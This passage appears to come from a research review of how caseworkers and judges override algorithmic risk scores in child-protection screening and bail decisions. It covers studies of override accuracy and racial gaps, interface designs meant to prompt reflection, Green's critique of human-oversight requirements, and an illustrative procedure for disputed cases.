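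Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if Allegheny's staff had never overridden the tool. They treated a score of 15 or more as a decision to investigate and compared these decisions with the ones staff made between August 2016 and May 2018. The county has never let the tool decide by itself.

After the researchers finished the paper, the county told them about errors in the data and sent a better version. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published the corrected results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

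| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Part of the difference comes from the cut-off. In the corrected data, the hypothetical policy would have investigated about 59 percent of these Black and White children, while staff investigated about 47 percent. A policy that investigates more families can have a wider gap for that reason alone. Fogliato and colleagues made a fairer comparison with a policy of investigating the highest-scoring reports, up to the same total as staff. That policy would have investigated 66 percent of reports involving Black children and 51 percent of the rest, a gap of 15 points. Staff investigated 62 and 53 percent, so their gap was still clearly smaller, at 9 points.

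When the researchers visited in July 2021, staff said they gave old records less weight because they thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long record with public agencies, as Black families more often do. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, an account of the visit by one of the researchers, quotes a worker who said that "somebody who was in prison 10 years ago has nothing to do with" the present. A few said they deliberately tried to reduce racial disparities, but most thought a smaller gap was a by-product of looking at each family's circumstances. Some of these explanations may be hindsight, because the researchers had already shown staff the figures and were asking about decisions made at least three years earlier.

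Overrides can also widen racial gaps. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* describes economist Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the default for moderate-risk defendants was release without a cash payment. Judges overrode that default more often for Black defendants than for similar White defendants. Officials in both places had the same freedom to disagree, but their overrides had opposite effects on the gap.

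### Whether a smaller gap means better decisions

A narrower racial gap in investigation rates is not evidence that staff were right about individual families. A county that chose which families to investigate by lottery would have almost no gap, but it would protect children badly. The gap alone also does not show whether Black families score higher because their children are more often in danger, perhaps because more of them live in poverty, or because neighbours and teachers report them more readily. In the first case, identical investigation rates would leave more Black children unprotected. In the second, following the scores would subject Black families to needless investigations.

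Cheng and colleagues also tried to measure accuracy. They counted an investigation as correct if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a closed report as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the tool was right for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 percent for the tool and 50.4 percent for staff. Stapleton and colleagues rightly no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. A result that reverses after data cleaning is too fragile to support either side, and the measure also has the distortion that the researchers themselves describe. It also scores staff on predicting removals and new reports, when their job was to decide whether an allegation called for an investigation.

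Rittenhouse and colleagues studied the same tool, but they compared staff before and after its introduction rather than staff against the tool alone. They used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, helped to develop the tool.

Researchers found that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations, even though the gap would have been wide if the tool had decided alone. This is possible because the gap had two sources. Black children more often have high scores, but before the tool arrived, staff were also more likely to investigate Black children than White children *with the same score*. Among reports scoring 18 to 20, this difference was about 9 percentage points. It fell to about 3 points after the county made investigation the default for most of these reports. The tool reduced the unequal treatment of similar families,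 while staff kept the county from investigating as many Black families as it would have by following the scores alone.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked for signs that the decisions had become more accurate. They counted a closed report as a false negative if a child named in it entered foster care within six months, and an investigation as a false positive if investigators confirmed none of the allegations.

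| Share of all reports | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives, White children | 1.50% | 1.17% |
| False negatives, Black children | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| False positives, White children | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| False positives, Black children | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Staff therefore made fewer apparent mistakes of both kinds, for both groups. The researchers could check the fall in false positives against reports of abuse that the county must always investigate. False positives rose among those reports over the same period, so a general trend probably does not explain the improvement. The researchers could not check false negatives this way, because the county never closes those reports without investigating. A false negative is also counted only if someone reports a new concern about the child, so a drop in reporting would lower the count even if screening had not improved.

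Other researchers have found less change in the racial gap. Fogliato and colleagues, using data from 2015 to 2017, found a gap of about 9 points both before and after the tool was introduced. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, the gap fell from 7.8 to 7.1 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the overall gap dropped sharply in the year the tool arrived and then partly widened again, although the improvement for the highest scores lasted.

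The clearest improvement came where the county had made overriding harder, which suggests that staff should have investigated some of the high-risk reports they used to close. But staff still overrode some recommendations, and Rittenhouse and colleagues did not test whether the county would have done better without those overrides.

### Trials that gave the score to some staff

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems because they randomly assign who sees the score. In the Douglas County trial, which Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2025) studied, seeing the score made teams slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, but that does not by itself show that children were safer.

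Showing that would take a large trial, because severe harm is rare. Suppose a score reduced the share of children who come to severe harm from 4 to 3 percent. The usual formula for the number of children needed in each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, is roughly

16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. With p = 0.035 and d = 0.01, this gives about 5,400 children in each group. Brothers and sisters tend to share the same fate, so the real number would be higher. A small, prosperous county would need years to collect so many reports.

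*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by E. Jason Baron, Arkadev Ghosh and Richard Lombardo, describes the Northampton County trial, which covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Access to the score increased placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and reduced later reports of maltreatment, but it made little difference to lower-risk cases. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

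The fall in later reports is encouraging, but foster placements may explain part of it. Nobody can report parents for how they are treating a child at home while the child is living with a foster family. If the score put more children in foster care, later reports would have fallen somewhat even if the placements did not benefit the children. The services may also have helped. Comparing the children who stayed at home in both groups would not cleanly separate the two effects, because the score changed which children stayed.

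Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large western county where the score was unavailable in afternoon meetings because of a technical limitation rather than random assignment. Vaithianathan's research centre developed this tool too. The data cover about 130,000 records, one for each child on each report, from October 2020 to September 2023. In the analysis with the most controls, access to the score reduced the investigation rate by about 9 percentage points for reports in the "low" risk category, but only about 2 points for those in the "very low" category. It had no clear effect on high-risk reports.

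These estimates deserve caution because unreliable timestamps ruled out the before-and-after comparison described in the paper's abstract. The paper's simpler comparisons also conflict. In one, children were more likely to be reported again within two years if the team had consulted the score (56 percent versus 51 percent). In another, which used a larger sample, they were about 3 percentage points less likely. Teams chose when to consult the score, so neither figure reliably measures its effect.

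The effects also faded over time, even though teams consulted the score more. Staff may have begun opening it out of habit without paying attention to it. Or they may have learned from it. Staff in this county signed up for sessions as their schedules allowed, so someone who learned from the score to worry less about a certain kind of report could apply that lesson in a later session without the score. The difference between the sessions would then shrink even though the tool was working. Haim and Vaithianathan doubt that staff saw enough scores to learn this way.

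All three studies compare officials who have a score with officials who do not. They can show whether a score improves decisions when staff are free to reject it, but not whether the rejections themselves improve decisions. Testing that would require a third group that had to follow the score, and few child protection agencies would agree to that.

### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm

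In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang assessed overrides without forcing anyone to obey an algorithm. They studied American judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. The court usually finds out if a released defendant misses court or commits a new crime, but nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released.

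The researchers compared each judge with a version of the algorithm that released the same share of defendants, because a judge who detains nearly everyone will see little misconduct but will also lock up many people who would have caused no trouble. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by strict judges would have behaved.

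Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those released then miss court or commit a crime. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to 12 such cases, the judge's overrides produced four extra cases of misconduct. They brought no measurable benefit, because the judge detained as many people as the algorithm would have.

About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. A judge who picked ten people at random from the algorithm's release list to detain, and freed ten from its detention list to make room, would usually be detaining lower-risk people and releasing higher-risk ones.

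The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges relied more on relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to very noticeable events. The judges who did badly may well have believed they were also considering the whole person.

The findings depend on the assumption that researchers can extrapolate from lenient judges to people whom almost every judge would detain. The researchers also measure judges by misconduct alone. A judge might release a single parent with a slightly worse score because detention would put the children in care. That decision could be defensible, but it counts as an error under this measure. Still, such considerations seem unlikely to explain why so many judges did no better than chance.

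The trial with one judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm would have done worse by itself. The two studies are compatible if judges differ as much as Angelova and colleagues say, because the judge in the trial may have been a good one.

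The bail evidence is a warning for child protection, but it does not apply directly. A bail algorithm uses the current charge as well as the defendant's past, so the judge may have little to add beyond an impression from a brief hearing. In Douglas County, the score did not include the allegation, which screeners had just spent several minutes discussing. The screeners therefore had more opportunity than the judges to know something important that the score left out. No study has measured in the same way whether they used that information better than the judges used theirs.

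### A score that was not worth arguing with

A disagreement is useful only if the algorithm's score is informative. In *Failing Our Youngest*, Therese Moreau Hansen, Roberta Sinatra and Vedran Sekara (2024) audited an algorithm that researchers had developed to help Danish caseworkers assess reports about children at risk. They found inconsistent risk scores and discrimination by age. They also found information leakage, meaning that the data used to build and test the model contained clues to the answer that would not be available in real use. Leakage makes a model look more accurate in testing than it will be in practice. They advised against using the tool.

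Suppose two children have the same history, but one scores much higher because of an age difference that has little to do with danger. A caseworker who disagrees with the higher score and rechecks the file is spending time on a fault in the software, and the decision gets worse if the caseworker defers to the score.

In the earlier example, an official who is right 80 percent of the time was right in only about 63 percent of disagreements with a fairly good system, so a disagreement was a reason to look again. If the system were a coin toss, a disagreement would give the official no information about whether the decision was right. The official would be right and the coin wrong in 40 percent of cases, and the official wrong and the coin right in 10 percent. The official would therefore be right in 40 of every 50 disagreements, or 80 percent, the same rate as across all cases.

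A caseworker cannot tell from a single case whether a system's scores predict anything relevant, because systems that do and systems that don't both produce confident-looking numbers and sometimes contradict a good decision. An agency has to test this beforehand on cases that were not used to build the model. It also has to keep checking once the system is in use, since Allegheny's tool was soundly designed but still displayed wrong scores for many months.

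### When an override is likely to help

The evidence supports overrides that rest on a relevant fact missing from the score. In Allegheny, some families' scores were too low, but staff made good decisions about those families when they could read the correct records and had heard the allegation. The few judges who beat the algorithm also seem to have had relevant information of their own. Someone who simply gives less weight to a long history is reweighing information the model has already counted, and weighing such information is what the model does best.

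Additional information does not necessarily make an override better, because it may be vivid without being informative. A shocking detail in a caller's account, or a recent case that ended in a child's death, can lead an official to override a low score for a family in no unusual danger. Officials can test this by asking whether the same fact would change their decision for another family with the same score. Rittenhouse and colleagues found unequal treatment before the tool was introduced, which suggests that screeners did not always apply their reasons equally to everyone.

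A team may accept the prediction and still override the algorithm because of the legal threshold or because a social worker is already visiting. Data on later removals cannot test such an override. A supervisor would have to check whether the team read the law correctly and whether the social worker really was visiting.

An agency can still test whether its overrides as a whole are better than chance. Suppose 100 reports have a score of 20, and 35 of them would lead to a removal within two years if staff investigated them all. Staff override the score on 20 of the reports and close them without investigating. If they chose those 20 at random, about seven of the 35 would be among them. If only two are, staff were picking out safer families. If ten are, choosing at random would have been better. The agency will not see all of these outcomes for the closed reports, so it would have to estimate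 them from hospital records or by comparing stricter and more lenient staff.

Individual officials are even less able to judge their own decisions. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to families after making a recommendation, whether or not anyone investigated. A screener whose overrides were no better than chance would have had as little reason to change as one whose overrides were consistently good.

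## Designs meant to turn disagreement into reflection

Staff who never learn how their overrides turned out could still make better use of a disagreement if their procedures prompted them to look at the evidence again. Researchers have proposed several such procedures and tested some of them, mostly on volunteers recruited online.

### Deciding before seeing the score

The simplest design has caseworkers record a decision before they see the score, which lets the agency count disagreements. Suppose a team handles 200 reports, 40 of its first decisions conflict with the score, and it changes six of those 40 to match the score. The usual records would show only the 34 overrides. If the first decisions were recorded too, a reviewer could also find the six changes and ask what prompted them.

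Deciding first should also protect against anchoring, the tendency to start from the first number one sees and adjust it too little. Agudo and colleagues had in mind RisCanvi, which rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating before they confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, according to figures the researchers cite.

The first experiment had 150 Spanish participants, none of them recruited as officials. Each read three criminal cases with seven witness statements and rated the chance that the defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also gave a rating, which in the last case contradicted the witnesses. Half the participants saw the AI's rating before giving their own, and half saw it afterwards.

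In the misleading case, 66 percent of those who judged first gave the answer the witnesses supported, compared with 37 percent of those who had already seen the AI's rating. But the people who judged first then saw the wrong rating too, and could confirm or change their answer. Afterward, only 43 percent gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34 percent in the other group.

Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up with the AI's wrong answer. Another 32 ended up with the right one, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". A middle answer is understandable when one doesn't know whether to believe the witnesses or the AI, but choosing it doesn't require another look at the evidence. A screening team doesn't have that option, since it must either send an investigator or not.

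The second experiment, with 260 participants and nine clearer cases, gave similar results. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who judged before seeing wrong advice rated defendants at 18 when the witnesses suggested innocence and 80 when they suggested guilt. People who had already seen the wrong advice gave 28 and 71. Once the advice was on the screen, about 30 percent of each group answered all three misleading cases correctly. (The final answers used the three-option scale again, so we can't tell how many people abandoned a good first judgement.)

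Agudo and colleagues conclude that a person should judge first, with the AI as a second opinion, and that a third party should settle any conflict between them. The results give some support to the first part of this advice, but the researchers did not test the use of a third party.

Judging first can also make people too attached to their own view. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The sample was small, but the participants were professionals doing a familiar task, and the result fits Tetlock's finding that people become more rigid after committing to a view.

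A team might avoid some of this rigidity if each member privately wrote a provisional view before anyone spoke, such as "probably close, 70 percent sure, would investigate if there is an earlier report of the same kind". Members would not yet have defended a decision in front of colleagues, as the Douglas County teams had by the time they opened the score. They would also have written down in advance what would be a reason to change their view.

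### Making people stop and think

To interrupt quick, habitual judgements, doctors use checklists, pauses and instructions to rule out another diagnosis. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 online participants. The participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one.

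A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it had identified the wrong ingredient. One design hid the suggestion until participants clicked to see it. Another made them answer first and then let them change their answer. The third showed a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

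| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad suggestions. Yet they hardly changed overall accuracy, which implies that participants did worse when the AI was right. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, and the averages in the table imply that accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72 to 67 percent. On those figures, a forcing design would improve accuracy only if the tool was wrong more than about one time in five. This threshold is very rough because the 5-point fall could be due to chance, but an agency would still need to know how often its tool is wrong before deciding that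 a delay is worth it.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their study gives no evidence that answering first works better than waiting. Participants who liked and trusted their version of the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An agency that chose a design based on staff preference could therefore end up with a less effective one.

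The researchers also checked whether the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. On the full task, which included picking an ingredient to remove and choosing its replacement, these people went from 2 to 11 percent correct when the AI was wrong, while the others went from 3 to 6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove, so the evidence that the designs helped one group more is mixed.

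A 30-second wait might help someone who would otherwise click immediately. It would probably do little for a screening team that has already discussed a family for ten minutes, and an official with 40 cases to finish might spend it reading email. If a prompt appears on every case, staff are also likely to dismiss it, as hospital doctors did with the drug warnings they overrode without giving a reason. It would make more sense to interrupt staff only when their recorded decision conflicts with the score.

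Agencies can also warn staff that the tool makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* tested such a warning on non-experts doing a simulated medical task. The researchers found no evidence that it mattered whether the AI's errors were false alarms or missed cases, but they note that participants may not have cared about the difference. Child-protection staff do care, so a useful warning for them would probably have to specify which error the tool makes more often.

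### Questions and evidence instead of a verdict

Software can also present questions about a person's reasoning instead of a verdict, as Cornelissen and colleagues proposed in *Reflection Machines* (2022). A screener who had decided to close a report might see: "This is the fourth report on this family in a year. What makes this one less serious than the one you investigated?"

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, an experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) with about 200 participants, suggests that questions can help. People judged the logical validity of short arguments better when an AI asked a question about the reasoning than when it explained the answer. With that prompt, they could find a flaw in the text itself, but a screener may be missing a fact that is not in the text, and a question then helps only if there is time to find it.

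Language models make longer exchanges possible. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2025), Shuai Ma and colleagues had participants assess graduate-school applicants with an AI that compared its assessment with theirs point by point and discussed the differences, after which either side could revise. In this exploratory test, participants did better and relied on the AI more appropriately than with a conventional assistant that explained its recommendations. A caseworker could use such a discussion to learn that a score is high because of one old report. But a fluent AI might also talk a caseworker out of a sound objection, and a later inquiry could see from the transcript every warning the caseworker had rejected.

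Some disagreements concern values more than facts, such as how far to intrude on a family to prevent an uncertain harm. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) proposes that people and software examine such questions together, with the software detecting situations that call for it. It notes that people asked to do this alone may have too much to take in, and may lose interest if the occasions are rare.

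In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes "evaluative AI", tools that help people test their own hypotheses instead of recommending an answer and then justifying it. For example, the skin-cancer tool in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) shows users which features of an image count for and against each possible diagnosis.

These tools can use a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a screening decision it might be

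weight of a fact = log [ share of later-removed children with this fact ÷ share of other children with it ]

Suppose two earlier investigations are three times as common among children who are later removed as among other children, so they get a weight of log 3, or +1.1. A parent's steady attendance at a treatment programme is half as common, so it gets a weight of log 0.5, or −0.7. The sum is +0.4, which multiplies the odds of removal by 1.5. If a child's chance of removal was 10 percent before anyone considered these facts, it would rise to about 14 percent. The caseworker would see both facts and their weights, and could object that the parent left the programme last month.

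The weights can be added only if the facts are separate pieces of evidence. An earlier investigation and a parent's arrest may both come from the same incident, in which case adding their weights would count it twice. The list would also have the same gaps as the data behind it, so in Douglas County it could not include anything the caller had just said.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach in behavioural experiments. Participants who saw evidence for and against a hypothesis made more accurate decisions, and relied on the AI less, than participants who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. However, they were slightly more likely than those who saw a recommendation to ignore the AI's help when they should have used it. Unlike Buçinca and colleagues' designs, this one improved overall accuracy.

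The drawback is that these designs take more effort to use. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study from medicine, notes that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation, and that the extra work is worthwhile mainly when the stakes are high and there is time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made at scale. Child-protection screening involves both high stakes and large numbers of reports, so it is hard to say which approach suits it better. An agency could compromise by showing a score on most reports and a list of evidence on the disputed ones.

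A list of evidence on both sides also makes rationalisation easier, because it gives a team that wants to close a report ready-made reasons to do so. An older experiment suggests a remedy. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that people stopped judging studies by whether they liked the results when asked to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had come out the other way. Telling them to be fair did not have this effect. A team that doubts a score of 19 because the score leaves out the allegation could ask itself whether it would have raised the same objection to a score of 2.

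### Practising disagreement

Allegheny's screeners taught themselves how their tool worked by guessing scores and comparing notes. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes an effort to design training with the county's workers, though the researchers did not plan to fully develop or deploy it there.

*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised online experiment that tested training for child-maltreatment screening. The researchers define "critical use" as the ability to weigh a prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks. Most training experiments score people by whether they followed the AI when it was right, but screening often has no agreed right answer, so the researchers looked at how participants reasoned and when they disagreed with the AI.

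Novices practised on cases in quick succession, where mistakes harmed nobody. Their pattern of disagreement with the AI came to resemble that of experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that they used the stories in the case descriptions, which were not among the model's inputs, to decide when to rely on its predictions.

This is encouraging because new screeners in a real office need a long time to see that many cases. Whether the training improves decisions depends on whether experienced workers disagree with the tool for good reasons. The senior screeners in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* investigated more readily than their junior colleagues, so training that copied them could pass on their caution along with their skill. The participants also practised without a supervisor, a backlog or a monthly meeting about override rates, any of which could undo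 what they had learned.

### Reasons, reviews and blame

If writing is a burden, as in the earlier calculation about one-sided forms, an agency can ask for the same short reason whether staff agree or disagree with the tool. A useful question is "Which fact about this family mattered most?" because "policy followed" does not answer it. Staff who agree with the tool without opening the file would at least have to find a fact. But staff soon give stock answers to a form that appears on every case, so someone has to read a sample of the answers.

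That sample should include decisions in which caseworkers agreed with the tool. Suppose an agency makes 4,000 decisions in a year, of which 200 are overrides. It picks 100 overrides and 100 agreements at random and gives them to experienced reviewers, who see neither the score nor the original decision. The reviewers disagree with 30 of the overrides and 10 of the agreements. At those rates, the year's decisions would include about 60 doubtful overrides and 380 doubtful agreements. An agency that reviewed only overrides would miss most of its doubtful decisions, and staff would learn that they can avoid review by agreeing with the tool.

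Colleagues can discuss a disagreement before the decision is final. The county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied already held meetings where this could happen, with a lead supervisor and up to three caseworkers meeting for an hour at a time. Discussion can still reinforce a group's first answer, especially if the supervisor speaks first. Assigning one member to argue for the score might help, provided a different person does it each time and colleagues don't treat it as a formality.

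Feedback on outcomes would help staff learn, but one person usually handles too few cases in a year for the results to be reliable. Suppose a screener closes 30 high-scoring reports in a year, and a fifth of such reports are normally followed by a serious new concern. The screener should expect about six, but anything from two to ten would be unremarkable, so one bad year would be weak evidence of poor judgement. Results for a whole office over several years are more reliable. They should also cover children who came to no known harm, because staff who hear only about tragedies will learn to investigate too many reports.

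Staff are more likely to admit doubt in writing if the agency promises to judge an override by what they knew at the time. Similarly, pilots in the United States who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A child-protection agency can make such a promise about its own discipline, but it can't bind a court or a newspaper. It also has to keep the promise after a child has been hurt, when the pressure to find a culprit is greatest, and staff probably won't believe the promise until they have seen the agency do so.

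### What agencies have tried

Agencies already use some of these measures, but that doesn't show that the measures make staff think. Even the trial by Grimon and Mills varied only whether teams saw a score, not what they had to do when they disagreed with it.

| Design | Use in public agencies | Test of its effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, then see the score | Douglas County, after a four-week trial of both orders | Experiments with lay people and veterinary radiologists |
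| Delay, or score on request | None described here | Online experiment about meals |
| Questions, or evidence for and against | None described here | Experiments outside public agencies |
| Practice in critical use | Ordinary training only | Online experiment on child-maltreatment screening |
| Reason for overriding | Allegheny County, UK Home Office | No controlled comparison |
| Reason for either decision | Proposal | None described here |
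| Team discussion | Colorado counties | No comparison with and without it |
| Blind review of overrides and agreements | Proposal | None described here |
| Feedback on outcomes, protection from blame | Proposals | None described here |

An agency could test several of these designs cheaply. Screening teams meet every working day, so it could randomly choose which meetings use a new procedure and compare how often teams open an old file after seeing the score, with and without the procedure. Detecting better outcomes for children would take far longer.

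### Green's objection to relying on oversight

All these designs assume that the caseworker is the right safeguard against a poor score. Green (2021) disputes this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents, including some on Allegheny's tool. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

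Green argues that most research shows people cannot do what these policies require. They follow bad advice, their overrides often make decisions worse, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong recommendations. Agencies also usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is a harder task than the one they had before.

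Green argues that requiring human oversight itself does harm, because it makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who used the tool instead of those who chose it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green replies that the chief and the vendors had decided to use a system known to have low accuracy on Black faces in a city with a large Black population.

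He finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them.

Green calls forcing functions promising and wants researchers to evaluate training, written justifications and supervisors' approval. But he doubts that these measures can fully solve the problem, and adds that even perfect oversight would make it harder to oppose a tool that is unjust when it works as intended. He would require agencies, before using an algorithm, to justify in writing why it suits the decision at all, show evidence that staff can oversee it, and obtain public approval.

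Green's argument can be questioned because much of the research Green cites comes from simulated decisions, and the results from real offices are mixed. Allegheny's staff handled wrong scores well, while most of the bail judges made decisions worse by overriding the algorithm. The evidence supports testing oversight in each agency, as Green asks, more than it supports assuming that oversight fails.

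Green says that if an algorithm ignores something essential to a decision, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. Douglas County's score ignores the allegation, which is essential. A defender of the tools could reply that a family's history is also incomplete by itself, yet nobody thinks screeners should stop reading it. Green's scheme is compatible with this argument, because he would allow a trustworthy algorithm to play a part in a decision that needs discretion if rigorous research shows that it helps.

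People still disagree about whether only the algorithm has to be justified. Green would leave decisions to people until an agency shows that adding the algorithm improves those decisions. But before Allegheny had its tool, screeners treated Black and White families differently even when they would have received the same score, so one might argue that the old way of deciding also needs a justification.

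The charge that oversight protects bad tools is hardest to answer where no one acts on caseworkers' disagreements, as Allegheny's staff believed happened there. If overrides went to someone with the power to correct or withdraw the tool, caseworkers would be helping to expose a faulty one. An agency could commit in advance, for example, to suspending the tool if blind reviewers side with staff in most of a year's disputes.

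### A worked procedure for a disputed decision

The following illustrative procedure combines several of the designs above. No agency has tested the combination, and the times are assumptions. In the example, a team of four normally handles five reports an hour. The agency has decided beforehand that it counts as a dispute to close a report that scores 18 or more, or to investigate one that scores 3 or less when the law does not require an investigation.

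| Step | Applies to | Minutes added |
|---|---|---|
| Each member privately writes a provisional decision, how sure they are and what would change it | Every report | 1 |
| The team discusses the report as usual, notes its first decision and opens the score | Every report | 0 |
| Someone who did not argue for the first decision reads out the earlier reports on the family | Disputes | 4 |
| The team names one fact that could settle the matter, and somebody looks it up or telephones | Disputes | 5 |
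| The team decides again and records both decisions and what it learned | Disputes | 1 |
| The team writes down the fact that mattered most | Every report | 1 |
| A supervisor from another team reviews the report without seeing the score or the decision | One report in 20, at random | 10, outside the meeting |

A meeting with five reports and no disputes would take 70 minutes instead of 60, and each dispute would add another 10. If one report in ten leads to a dispute, the average meeting lasts 75 minutes, which adds an hour of staff time for a team of four. The reviews add about two and a half minutes per meeting. If an agency introduced the steps without allowing time for them, teams would soon be filling in the first column from memory at the end.

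Suppose a nursery reports that a four-year-old girl often arrives tired and hungry. Three members of the team would close the report and one would investigate. They agree to close it, and then the score comes up as 18.

The member who wanted to investigate reads out two earlier reports. Both came from a hospital and said that the girl, who has diabetes, had missed appointments about her insulin. Nobody had connected this with her tiredness. The team agrees that it will still close the report if she has been attending, and investigate if she has not. A caseworker telephones the clinic, which the law in this imaginary state allows, and learns that the girl has missed her last two appointments.

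The record then reads: "First decision: close. Score 18. Hospital reports 2024 and 2025, missed insulin appointments. Clinic, 9:50: last two missed. Tiredness may be medical. Investigate today." If the clinic had said that she attended every month, the team would have closed the report with the same score, and the note would have been just as easy to check.
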